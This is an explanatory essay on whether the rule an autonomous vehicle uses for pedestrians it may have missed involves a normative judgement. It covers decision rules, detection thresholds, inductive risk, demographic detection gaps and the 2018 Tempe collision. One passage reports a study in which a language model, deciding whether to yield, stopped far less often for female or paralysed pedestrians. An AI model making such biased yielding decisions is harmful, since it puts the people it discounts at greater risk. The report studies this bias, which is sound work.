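# Whether the rule an autonomous vehicle follows for pedestrians it may have missed can be chosen without a normative judgement

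## The missed pedestrian and the choice of a rule

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle whose software steers, accelerates and brakes without a human driver. The software relies on sensors, mostly cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), and these never detect everything around the vehicle. They may miss a child behind a parked van or someone in a dark coat at the kerb. The vehicle must still pass at some speed, and any way of setting that speed to account for a pedestrian who might be there is a rule, even if nobody wrote it down.

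According to one argument, choosing the rule an autonomous vehicle follows for pedestrians it may have missed requires a normative judgement, that is, a judgement about what ought to be done, however good the engineering gets. The argument is meant to apply even if the choice is based on good probabilities, careful tuning, optimisation, decision theory, a formal model of safe driving, the example of a competent human driver, or the law.

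The dispute belongs to machine ethics, which studies how machines might behave morally and how designers could ensure that they do. Writers on autonomous vehicles have relied heavily on the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Lundgren (2020), in *Safety requirements vs. crashing ethically*, considers this a poor method and repeats an engineer's remark that a car in such a dilemma has usually made its mistake a couple of seconds earlier. That is a fair answer to the trolley problem, but it doesn't address the ordinary driving in those earlier seconds, where Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, had already located the ethics. A loaded tractor trailer at 100 km/h takes eight seconds to stop and a passenger car takes three, and nobody can predict what everything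 nearby will do in that time. Either the programmer beforehand or the software on the road therefore has to determine how much risk is acceptable and who should bear it. Goodall considers both to be ethical questions. He replies to critics who object that hard cases are rare that ethical decisions arise wherever there is risk, and that driving always involves some. He thinks the trolley problem is easier than ordinary driving because it consists of a single decision with known consequences.

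The German research institute bidt gives the everyday example of a vehicle that leaves a cyclist less room, which raises both the probability of a collision and the expected harm from one. A software setting that does this raises the risk for people on every street where the fleet drives, rather than only for those around one careless driver.

### How a pedestrian goes unseen

An unseen hazard is a person or object that may be in the vehicle's path but is hidden from view, missed by the software, or mistaken for something else. The software has different information in each case.

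Occlusion occurs when an object, such as a parked van, blocks the sensors' view. The software can at least work out where it cannot see. *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a method that fills the hidden zone with phantom vehicles, which represent road users who might be there. The method assigns a higher risk as the zone gets longer and uses the result to set limits on the vehicle's speed. In support, the paper cites expert human drivers, who tend to change their speed rather than their path in such places.

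A system can also fail to detect a pedestrian in plain view. This error is a false negative, or miss, while reporting a pedestrian who is not there is a false positive, or false alarm. Stanford CIS (2015), the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford's law school, noted both errors in automatic emergency braking and steering systems, some of them already on the market, and concluded that automation does not end uncertainty. A miss is harder to handle than an occlusion in one respect, because the software has no record that the pedestrian's position is doubtful. Any caution has to come from the designers' knowledge of how often the system misses people, and from how much evidence they require before it reports a pedestrian.

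A misclassification occurs when the system detects an object but identifies it as the wrong kind. Goodall lists such perceptual errors among the causes of collisions, alongside hardware failures, software bugs and errors of reasoning. The harm arises when the software forecasts movement, because it predicts that a pedestrian labelled as a signpost will stay still. Even with a correct label, the software must still estimate whether a woman standing at the kerb is about to step into the road.

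### From sensors to speed

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical design as a chain. Sensors collect raw data, and a perception module detects and classifies objects and estimates their positions and velocities. A prediction module forecasts where the objects will go over the next several seconds. The planner then chooses the vehicle's path and speed, and a control layer converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. Each stage passes a summary to the next, such as a box around each object. If perception misses a pedestrian, the prediction module does not forecast that person's movement, and the planner plans for an empty lane unless someone has built in a margin for undetected people. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls these interfaces brittle and notes that a perception module may do well on detection measures that are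 only weakly related to planning.

That brittleness is one reason developers have turned to end-to-end systems, whose stages are trained together to produce the final driving behaviour. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Tesla scrapped its older code for such a design, and quotes the explanation that "codifying human values was really difficult". Waymo (2026) combines fast sensor fusion for moment-to-moment control with a slower vision-language model that reasons over images and text to supply hints about unusual scenes.

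*A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) shows how a learned driver can acquire a rule for hidden pedestrians from its training data. Some of the data come from a scripted "expert" that drives past hidden areas in simulation. Each scene in which a pedestrian emerges is paired with one in which nobody does. The expert approaches the same way in both, travelling at the recorded speed, slowing down before the hidden area and holding the lower speed. If a pedestrian appears, it brakes to a stop, waits until that person is 1.5 metres past the centre of its route, and then waits another half second. If nobody appears, it keeps to the lower speed through the danger point and only then accelerates. A network trained on such scenes should learn to slow down for people who mostly turn out not to be there. Whoever set that lower speed therefore decided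 how much delay a possible pedestrian is worth, even though nobody wrote a decision rule into the network.

### Credences, utilities and the rule

Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, lays out the parts of such a decision using the example of a pedestrian who may or may not step into the road. There are two possible worlds, one in which she does and one in which she does not, and a set of available acts, each with an outcome in each world. Choosing between the acts requires three further elements.

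A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, here the degree of belief that the pedestrian will step out. A utility function ranks numerically how good or bad each outcome is. A decision rule selects an act given the outcomes, their utilities and any credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) makes the same division and calls the decision rule an "aggregation norm". The name fits because the rule combines what happens across the possible worlds into one verdict.

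Engineers use the same parts under other names. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) considers a vehicle with a group of pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. The worlds are four scenarios, including one in which every pedestrian stays off the road. The acts are candidate trajectories, including one that keeps to 15 metres per second and shifts a metre sideways. A collision's badness is measured by the square of the speed at impact, so a collision at 10 metres per second counts four times as much as one at 5. Someone had to choose to square the speed, and that choice is already part of the utility function.

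Three decision rules are enough to show what is at stake.

- The expected-value rule selects the act with the best probability-weighted average outcome. For an act *a* and worlds *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, the average is cr(*w*₁)·u(*a*, *w*₁) + … + cr(*w*ₙ)·u(*a*, *w*ₙ), where cr is the credence and u the utility.
- Maximin selects the act whose worst possible outcome is least bad, whatever its probability.
- A de minimis rule treats possibilities below a set probability as if they could not happen, and then compares what remains. Smith, in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, defines a de minimis risk as one so small that a decision-maker may legitimately ignore it, and observes that people do this daily although expected utility theory has no place for it.

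### A child behind a van

This example and its numbers are invented. A car approaches a parked van, and the probability that a child steps out from behind it is 1 in 10,000. The car can keep its normal speed, slow down or crawl. Losses are in arbitrary units, and the loss from delay counts whether or not the child appears.

| Act | Loss if the child steps out | Loss from delay | Expected loss | Worst-case loss | Loss if one ignores the child |
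| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep normal speed | 40,000 | 0 | 4 | 40,000 | 0 |
| Slow down | 10,000 | 2 | 3 | 10,002 | 2 |
| Crawl | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Slowing down has an expected loss of 3 (10,000 divided by 10,000, plus 2 for the delay). This is the lowest of the three options, so the expected-value rule selects it. Maximin is based only on the worst case and selects crawling. A de minimis rule with a cut-off of 1 in 1,000 excludes the child, whose probability is 1 in 10,000, and selects normal speed. The three rules select different speeds even though the street and the badness of every outcome are the same.

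Whether the rules disagree depends on the probability. Under the expected-value rule, the car slows down if the probability is between 1 in 15,000 and about 1 in 3,300, keeps to normal speed below that range, and crawls above it. At 1 in 2,000, the expected-value rule has the car crawl, while the de minimis rule still has it drive past at normal speed. Maximin has it crawl whether the probability is 1 in a billion or 1 in 10. At 1 in 100, all three rules have the car crawl, provided the de minimis rule takes the expected value over the outcomes it doesn't ignore. The rules disagree when a severe harm is improbable and the precaution has a small drawback every time, which fairly describes driving past parked vans.

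Each of the three rules is open to an obvious objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents maximin as a rule for complete ignorance, when one knows nothing about which world is actual, and a designer with a decent estimate of 1 in 10,000 is not that ignorant. But suppose the designer doesn't know the exact probability and trusts only that it lies between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 2,000. A relative of maximin then compares the worst expected loss over that range, which is 20 for normal speed, 7 for slowing down and 5 for crawling, and selects crawling.

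Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argue that no de minimis threshold belongs in a normative theory of decision-making, because either it recommends ignoring risks that nobody should ignore, even the certain death of a person, or ordinary people with limited information cannot use it. The van example suggests how the problem arises. A single pass falls below the cut-off, but over 10,000 such passes by a fleet, about one child can be expected to step out, and the rule doesn't specify whether to count by the pass or by the fleet. Smith defends the idea by adding to decision theory a conception of risk that does not rest on probability.

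Using the expected-value rule is a choice, though the rule is so familiar in engineering that it can look like plain arithmetic. Jeremy, an early machine-ethics program that Goodall describes, scored each outcome by multiplying the intensity of its utility, its duration and its probability. The user estimated all three numbers, but the instruction to multiply them was built into the program.

### The argument in premises

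The case for calling the choice normative runs as follows.

1. Whenever a vehicle moves where an unseen pedestrian may be, some rule connects that uncertainty with its speed, even if only by default.
2. The facts, probabilities included, and the values of the outcomes do not select the rule.
3. Different rules impose different risks on different people.
4. Therefore anyone who is to justify one rule over another needs a reason about what ought to be done.

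Engineers are most likely to resist the claim about defaults, since many systems contain no code that looks like a decision rule. But a planner that responds only to reported objects behaves as if every unreported pedestrian had probability zero, which amounts to a de minimis rule with a very high cut-off. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020), a companion to Goodall's paper, proposes that a vehicle should "brake and evade" wherever its rules run out, conflict or leave the ethical action uncertain. That is also a default, and someone has to defend it against the alternatives. A learned driving system may follow no single principle. It may slow down beside vans, as the expected-value rule would require, but ignore gaps between buses. Because such a system still distributes risk, *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020)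 holds that the move from programmed to learned behaviour complicates the ethics without changing its basic structure: the values that would rightly guide direct programming should guide less direct methods as far as possible.

There are two ways to resist the claim that facts and outcome values leave the rule open. One is to say that rationality alone requires the expected-value rule, but decision theorists disagree about that. The other is to define outcomes more broadly. Keeling's definition already includes whether the vehicle killed a pedestrian or allowed her to die, and one could go further and count "a child ran a risk" as a bad outcome in its own right. The expected-value rule might then give any verdict one likes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) casts doubt on this approach by arguing that what is wrong with taking a risk need not be a property of any outcome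 that might follow. In its example, throwing a brick down onto a person differs morally from throwing one down without checking whether anybody is below, and a probability calculation does not obviously express the difference. Even if the approach worked, it would only move the normative judgement from the rule into the utility function.

An older division of labour lies behind this, in which moral philosophy evaluates outcomes and decision theory handles uncertainty. Lundgren, following the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, rejects that division because he thinks risk itself needs moral evaluation. He accuses Keeling of missing the point by arguing that risk does not make trolley cases irrelevant. The two may be closer about rules than the exchange suggests. Keeling claims that trolley cases help to fix the utility function, and he grants that risky cases raise an additional problem of how to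 reason about utilities across worlds. The van example isolates this additional problem.

The choice of rule also affects who bears the risks and losses. At normal speed, the child bears nearly all the risk and the passengers save some seconds. Crawling delays the passengers and the drivers behind them. The expected-value rule adds up these gains and losses without regard to who bears them, unless the utility function accounts for that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of choosing between exposing one person to a 0.9 probability of death and exposing each of a hundred people to a probability of 0.01. The expected numbers of deaths are 0.9 and 1, so the rule requires exposing the one person. Many people would object that this is unfair to him. A rule based on rights also needs qualification, because a strict right never to be put at risk by others would forbid driving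 altogether. Hansson proposes that the right exists but can be overridden, for instance when people exchange risks to their mutual advantage, such as when I may endanger you by driving because you may endanger me. This justification is harder to apply to a child, who does not drive.

The argument allows that someone could pick a rule arbitrarily, or without noticing, and so make no normative judgement in any ordinary sense. But it implies that nobody could defend the choice to the child's parents or to a regulator by appealing only to measurements and the agreed badness of each outcome.

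### Normative, moral, and whose decision

People who accept the argument often conclude more than it supports, partly because "normative" covers norms of rationality as well as morality. A gambler who stakes only his own money and wonders whether to maximise his average winnings is asking what he ought to do, even if the answer affects nobody else. If a designer adopts the expected-value rule because it seems the rational way to handle uncertainty, that judgement is normative in this broad sense, but so far it is not moral.

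The choice of rule becomes moral because of how it distributes risk. Passengers who trade their own safety against their own time can treat the choice as a matter of prudence. In the van case, the person who saves time is not the person who might die, so any reason for the trade has to take the child's claim into account. A critic could accept that the choice is normative but deny that it is moral, perhaps on the ground that everyone is a pedestrian sometimes and the risks even out. But that denial is itself a claim about fairness, so it is difficult to avoid ethics.

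Engineers need not be the ones who decide. A legislature or regulator could fix the rule, or the car's owner could choose it through a setting. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* calls for developers, lawyers, transportation engineers and ethicists to agree on open standards, partly to discourage manufacturers from building in too much protection for their own vehicles. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, shows that who decides also affects which rule looks right. If the car acts on behalf of an individual user, it should be able to reflect the caution that people often show in single choices, even if the average outcome is somewhat worse. If it acts on behalf of a designer or regulator responsible for many thousands of similar choices, Thoma argues, it should follow the average, because over so many choices this almost certainly produces the better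 total. A driver who passes one van and a company whose fleet passes ten thousand may therefore have good reasons to prefer different speeds. Where no legislator, regulator or owner has specified anything, whoever writes the cost function or scripts the training scene sets the number in practice.

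## Deciding when a detection counts as a pedestrian

A pedestrian detector usually draws boxes around parts of a camera image and gives each a score between 0 and 1, which is higher the more the contents look like a person. Developers choose a threshold, and the rest of the software receives only the boxes that score above it. A shape at the kerb that scores 0.3 therefore counts as a pedestrian if the threshold is 0.25, but not if it is 0.5.

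Engineers could treat this threshold as a tuning parameter, trying values until the car drives well. *Autonomous Vehicles and Avoiding the Trolley (Dilemma)* recommends that ethicists look at perception and classification rather than at the Moral Machine, an MIT experiment that asked the public whom a car should spare in a crash. The threshold is a good place to start because it is a single number, and anyone with labelled test data can count the people it leaves out.

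### Misses against false alarms

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) measured the misses at four thresholds, using 194,909 pedestrians in street images from 31 European cities. The table gives the share of pedestrians missed by each of four of the eight detectors tested.

| Detector | Threshold 0 | Threshold 0.25 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 |
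| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cascade R-CNN | 1.20% | 5.63% | 8.14% | 10.80% |
| CSP | 12.61% | 25.14% | 35.77% | 52.23% |
| MGAN | 15.08% | 41.87% | 44.36% | 46.98% |
| ALFNet | 7.17% | 34.11% | 43.94% | 60.62% |

At a threshold of 0.5, Cascade R-CNN missed about one pedestrian in twelve and ALFNet missed more than two in five, so the same threshold can produce very different miss rates in different detectors. Even at a threshold of 0, every detector missed some pedestrians because it drew no adequate box around them, and no choice of threshold can correct those misses.

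These rates come from single images. A car records the same person in many successive frames and often has radar or lidar as well, so it would miss far fewer people. Moving the threshold still has a large effect, and a developer who looked only at misses would set it to 0, but that would also let through the detector's random guesses. A car that brakes hard for a plastic bag delays its passengers and may get hit from behind. The wish to avoid such braking played a part in the fatal collision in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

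### A formula for the threshold

The expected-value rule expresses this trade-off as a formula. Suppose the car can only brake or carry on, and let *p* be the credence that the object ahead is a person. Let *b* be the loss from braking needlessly and *h* the loss from not braking for a person. Braking for a person and carrying on along an empty road both count as zero loss.

- Braking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *b*, since it is a mistake only if nobody is there.
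- Carrying on has an expected cost of *p* × *h*, since it is a mistake only if somebody is.

The car should brake when *p* × *h* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *b*. Adding *p* × *b* to both sides gives *p* × (*b* + *h*) > *b*, so the car should brake when

*p* > *b* / (*b* + *h*).

If failing to brake for a person is 99 times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold for braking is a credence of 0.01. If it is 9,999 times as bad, the threshold is 0.0001. At a credence of 0.01, 99 stops in 100 are needless, and with the lower ratio, the harm prevented by the one necessary stop equals the harm done by the other 99.

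Neither ratio is excessive. If a needless stop costs 10 dollars in delay, discomfort and risk from the car behind, a ratio of 9,999 puts the cost of not braking for a person at just under 100,000 dollars, well below the value governments usually place on preventing one death. The comparison is a little unfair, because *h* is an average that includes cases where the person steps back in time or is injured rather than killed.

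The value of *h* also depends on who else might brake. Robohub's *Slow down that runaway ethical trolley* describes automatic emergency systems that brake or steer only just before a crash, when a human driver has failed to act. A miss by such a system often does no harm because the driver has already braked. In a driverless car nobody else can brake, so *h* is higher and the threshold should be lower, other things being equal. A developer who reused a threshold from driver assistance would also be assuming that a driver might brake.

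The formula takes a credence as input, and a detector's score is a credence only if the detector is calibrated. In a calibrated detector, the score matches how often the boxes given that score contain a person, so about one in ten boxes scored 0.1 do. The next example uses invented numbers and assumes calibration. Over some months, a fleet's detector draws 213,000 boxes, each with one of four scores.

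| Score | Boxes | People | Other objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 2,000 | 200 | 1,800 |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 10 | 9,990 |
| 0.00001 | 200,000 | 2 | 199,998 |

Each threshold then produces a certain number of misses and false alarms. The total costs below are in units of one needless stop.

| Threshold | Misses | False alarms | Total cost if *h* is 99 × *b* | Total cost if *h* is 9,999 × *b* |
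| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 212 | 100 | 21,088 | 2,119,888 |
| 0.01 | 12 | 1,900 | 3,088 | 121,888 |
| 0.0001 | 2 | 11,890 | 12,088 | 31,888 |
| 0 | 0 | 211,888 | 211,888 | 211,888 |

The formula gives the row with the lowest total loss in each case, which is 0.01 for the lower ratio and 0.0001 for the higher. Moving from 0.01 to 0.0001 spares ten people and adds 9,990 needless stops. Whether that is a good exchange depends on *h* and *b*, which are not in the test data.

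Maximin does not use the scores. The worst result of carrying on is *h* and the worst result of braking is *b*, so as long as *h* is larger, the car brakes for all 213,000 boxes. The detector also fails to draw boxes around some people, so carrying on along an apparently empty road has the same worst case, and under a consistent maximin rule the car would never be driven. The rule's recommendation can also change when the outcomes are described more fully. If a needless stop could lead to a fatal collision from behind, both acts have a death as their worst case, and maximin no longer favours braking.

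A company might prefer to cap false alarms and use the lowest threshold that respects the cap. This is attractive because passengers complain about needless stops and nobody has to state how much worse it is to miss a pedestrian than to stop needlessly. With a cap of 2,000 false alarms, the fleet can use a threshold of 0.01, which leaves 12 people undetected, while a cap of 200 requires a threshold of 0.5, which leaves 212. But choosing a cap still implies a judgement about how bad each error is. Under the stricter cap, a car doesn't brake for a box with a score of 0.1. By the expected-value rule, that is correct only if failing to brake for a person is less than nine times as bad as a needless stop, a ratio few companies would defend in public.

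The cap also makes the threshold depend on the wrong things. If the fleet moves to a district with more statues and person-sized bins, false alarms go up and the developers have to raise the threshold to stay within the cap. More pedestrians then go undetected, although hitting one is as bad as before.

### Inductive risk

Philosophers of science debated thresholds of this kind long before anyone needed one for a car. They use the term inductive risk for the risk of harm from accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Shimizu (2021), in *認識論と倫理学の交差点としての「帰納のリスク」* ("Inductive risk as an intersection of epistemology and ethics"), surveys the debate, starting from a 1953 paper by Richard Rudner.

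Rudner argued that because evidence never completely establishes a scientific hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how serious a mistake would be, typically in an ethical sense. In his examples, people should require a very high degree of confidence before accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but they can accept on weaker evidence that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner concluded that scientists make value judgements as part of doing science, and not merely when they choose a topic or decide what to do with the results.

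Shimizu works out the buckle case as a sampling test. An inspector draws 20 buckles from a batch of 1,000 and passes the batch if at most two are defective. A batch in which 10% are defective passes 67.7% of the time. If the inspector tolerates no defective buckles, such a batch passes only 12.2% of the time, but a normal batch, with 1% defective, fails 18.2% of the time instead of 0.1%. These percentages can be calculated statistically, but to choose between the two tests, the inspector has to weigh the buyer's losses against the manufacturer's. Choosing a detection threshold has the same structure, with the pedestrian in the buyer's place, although the pedestrian, unlike the buyer, has not agreed to a transaction.

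Isaac Levi resisted Rudner's argument in the early 1960s by arguing that scientists should care only about truth. He agreed that scientists accept hypotheses, but thought that in doing so they decide what to believe rather than how to act. If every right answer is worth 1 and every wrong answer 0, the best policy is to accept the more probable hypothesis, and nobody has to consider practical consequences.

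Applied to a detector, Levi's policy gives a threshold of 0.5, as the formula does when *b* equals *h*. Giving all errors the same weight may be neutral in a laboratory, but on a road it means treating a failure to brake for a person as no worse than stopping for a bin. Levi could fairly answer that he never offered his policy as a guide to action. A developer can't give that answer, because they need a rule for when the vehicle should brake.

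Carl Hempel, who held a similar view of pure research, granted that practical values belong in industrial quality control. A detector in a car is more like the buckle inspection than a theory of falling bodies, because it exists to affect what the car does. The argument from inductive risk is therefore stronger for vehicles than for science, where critics of Rudner often object that accepting a hypothesis has no fixed connection with any action.

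Some later defenders of Rudner use the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's distinction between belief and acceptance. In his sense, believing something means being disposed to feel that it is true, while accepting it means using it as a premise in deciding what to do. One can have good reasons, including ethical ones, to accept what one doesn't believe. A developer who sets the threshold at 0.01 knows that most of the boxes just above it contain no one, but she has still decided that the car should treat them as people.

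Rudner's argument shows only that a developer needs some value for *b* and *h*. Choosing between the expected-value rule, maximin and a cap is a further judgement.

### Leaving the judgement to the planner

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses, because they don't know how others will use the result and so can't weigh the consequences of an error. For example, a vaccine needs stricter testing for people than for animals, and the same finding about its safety might be used for either. Jeffrey thought scientists should instead assign probabilities to hypotheses and let whoever has to act weigh the consequences.

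A car could follow this advice if its perception module removed the threshold and passed every box to the planner with its probability attached. This would be good engineering, because a planner that receives probabilities can slow slightly at 0.01 and brake hard at 0.5, which it can't do if perception has already discarded the doubtful box. It would also suit companies that supply general-purpose detectors to others, since they may not know whether a detector will be used in a delivery robot moving at walking pace or in a lorry, and *h* is very different in the two.

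The planner must still choose a speed, and Goodall argues that allocating risk would be unavoidable even with perfect sensing. Any function from probabilities to braking depends on a judgement of how bad the two errors are and some rule for combining them. Jeffrey could accept all this, because he claimed only that the value judgement belongs to somebody other than the scientist. On his view, the people who write the planner make that judgement, and the perception team reports how likely it is that a person is there.

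That division works only if the probabilities are themselves free of value judgements. Rudner had already pointed out that reporting a probability means accepting a hypothesis about what it is. The reported probability may be too high or too low, and the two mistakes can have different consequences. Later writers whom Shimizu discusses add that calculating a probability involves choosing a model and starting assumptions, which affect the answer.

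Heather Douglas, whose 2000 paper revived the debate, extended inductive risk to decisions that scientists make long before they accept or reject a hypothesis. One of her examples is research on dioxins, in which pathologists had to judge whether ambiguous slides of rat liver showed tumours. If they count the doubtful slides as tumours, the chemical looks more dangerous than if they don't. Any probability of harm later calculated from the data depends on that decision.

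Labelling pedestrians involves decisions of the same kind. In *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) followed a common research convention and labelled only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or no occlusion. They counted a person as detected if the detector's box overlapped the true one by more than 50%. The convention is sensible for comparing detectors, since annotators can't reliably label a smudge, but it excludes a person half hidden by a van, however badly the detector does. A detector trained and calibrated on such labels would give good probabilities for pedestrians who are easy to see.

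Jeffrey's view is easier to defend for training. Developers train a network by minimising a loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the labels. The usual logarithmic loss is lowest on average when the network outputs the true probabilities, and its formula includes neither *b* nor *h*. With unlimited data and a network that could represent any pattern in them, training would produce something close to the neutral report that Jeffrey wanted.

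Real networks make errors, however, and the loss averages them over the people in the data. Children were only about 3% of the pedestrians whose age Li and colleagues labelled for testing (591 of 20,115). Based on the average miss rates in their paper, a detector that went from missing nearly half of the children to missing all of them would raise its overall miss rate by only about 1.6 percentage points. If the training data have a similar mix, developers would see little sign of such a failure in the loss. They can reweight the loss so that errors on a smaller group count for more. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) tried this for skin tone. Developers who give every image the same weight are also making a choice.

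Calibration has a similar weakness. Developers can adjust the scores so that, on average over some set of images, one in ten of the boxes scored 0.1 contains a person, but the true figure could be one in twenty at noon and one in four at dusk. A planner that receives 0.1 in both cases will be too cautious at noon and not cautious enough at dusk, even if its own rule is sound.

Some of these decisions don't require a moral judgement. Adding images of children to the training data may improve detection for children and harm nobody, and a developer needs no theory of fairness to do that. A moral judgement is needed when the labelling budget runs out, or when better detection of one group disadvantages another. Setting the threshold always requires one, because reducing either type of error increases the other.

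### Who gets missed

A single threshold doesn't give everyone the same chance of being detected, and the evidence for this is clearest for children. Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, added age and gender labels to an existing set of images and tested the 24 best methods on a standard benchmark. All 24 missed children more often than adults. They also did somewhat worse for one gender on average, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

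Li and colleagues tested eight newer detectors on 8,311 images from four datasets. Two annotators independently labelled age and gender, and an arbitrator settled disagreements. In the later version of the paper, retitled *Bias Behind the Wheel*, the detectors missed 43.89% of the children and 23.75% of the adults. The gap was much the same in the first version, where it was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. The likely cause is that children fill smaller boxes in the image, and detectors tend to miss small boxes whoever is in them.

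The evidence on skin tone is mixed, and the best-known figure has since been replaced. Wilson and colleagues divided the pedestrians in a large driving dataset into lighter and darker groups on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to classify skin, and found a disparity in detection that neither time of day nor occlusion explained. The best-known figure comes from the first version of a paper by Li and colleagues, which reported that detectors missed dark-skinned people more often by 7.52 percentage points on average. Nearly all of that gap came from two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, with gaps of 30.71 and 28.03 points. The average gap across the other six was about a quarter of a point. In the later version, the average over all eight fell to 0.44 points, which was not significant, and the three detectors that did show a significant gap missed light-skinned people more often.

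In the first version, gender made little difference to detection by day, but at night the detectors missed 40.05% of women and 36.55% of men. Darkness made detection worse for everyone, and pooling the day and night results would have hidden most of the gender difference.

Some gaps in detection depend on posture rather than social group. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that detectors did worse with people whose legs were together, whose arms were straight, or who were side-on to the camera. The side-on result is worrying because pedestrians crossing in front of a car are usually side-on to it. Hiding the lower body, as parked cars tend to do, impaired detection more than hiding the head or upper body.

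Their results also show that the threshold affects the size of such gaps. At a threshold of 0, Cascade R-CNN, the best of the eight detectors, missed people whose right knee was hidden at a rate 1.6 percentage points higher than people whose right knee was visible. At 0.75, the difference was 12.6 points. A developer who raises the threshold to get rid of false alarms therefore adds misses, especially among people who are already hard to detect.

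One remedy is to use a lower threshold for some boxes than for others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector misses 1% of adults and 2% of children at a threshold of 0.01, and that lowering the threshold to 0.002 for child-sized boxes reduces the children's figure to 1%. In the formula, 0.01 corresponds to an *h* of 99 times *b*, and 0.002 to an *h* of 499 times *b*. The developers could justify the lower threshold by arguing that failing to brake for a child is about five times as bad as failing to brake for an adult. Or they could argue that the two are equally bad but that every pedestrian should have the same chance of detection, even if achieving this for some requires more needless stops.

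Someone who applies the expected-value rule and gives every person the same *h* would reject the lower threshold. At the margin, the car would stop 500 times for each child it detects, but by that person's valuation only 100 stops are justified. The extra stops, mostly for hydrants, dogs and bins, would burden passengers and the drivers behind. Equal thresholds and equal miss rates are both recognisable ideas of fairness, but this detector cannot satisfy both. A better detector would ease the conflict. Cascade R-CNN had the fewest misses of the eight detectors and also the smallest gaps between groups, so improving accuracy need not make detection less fair.

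Even if a vehicle detected all pedestrians equally well, the software that decides how to respond might still treat them differently. In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four language models, a type of software that some researchers want to use for driving decisions. A vision-language model turned images of real streets into short descriptions, and the researchers checked these by hand and kept 3,157 in which a pedestrian was about to cross. They then varied only what the text revealed about that person. Three of the models stopped almost every time. The fourth, Qwen-3, stopped in 92% of cases when the text gave no gender, in 61% when the pedestrian was female, and in 10% when the pedestrian was paralysed. Most of the models were small, and the test used written scenes rather than cars, so these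 rates don't estimate what happens on the street.

The test also had a threshold. Yoldas and colleagues took the more probable of a model's two possible answers, stop or don't stop, as its decision, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5. A model that gave stopping a probability of 0.55 for most pedestrians and 0.45 for a paralysed one would always stop for most pedestrians and never stop for the paralysed one. With a threshold of 0.01, the same model would stop for all of them.

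## The 2018 collision in Tempe and the suppression of false alarms

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, a test vehicle run by Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across N. Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. This was the first recorded death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

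The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and reported no faults. But the software never recognised her as a pedestrian, and when it registered an emergency, a rule meant to limit false alarms suppressed braking for one second. The collision supports the argument that choosing such a rule is normative, but only if Uber's developers faced a trade-off, with something to lose either way. They needed no value judgement if they just made a mistake that anyone would want to correct, however they weighed pedestrians' safety against delay.

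### The last 5.6 seconds

The car, a modified Volvo XC90, had been driving itself for 19 minutes. The road was dry and lit, with a speed limit of 45 mph (72 km/h). There was no crosswalk where Herzberg crossed. Signs on the median directed pedestrians to use one, although brickwork there looked like a path. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

Uber's software classified each detected object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and predicted its path partly from that class. It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane, and it treated an "other" object as stationary. It also used each object's earlier positions, but discarded them whenever the object's class changed. The car's records show this sequence.

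| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path and response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path predicted; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the left lane and stationary, alternating |
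| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; steering round it is no longer possible, and the one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | The delay ends; an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
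| 0.02 | 39.0 | Not given | The operator turns the wheel |

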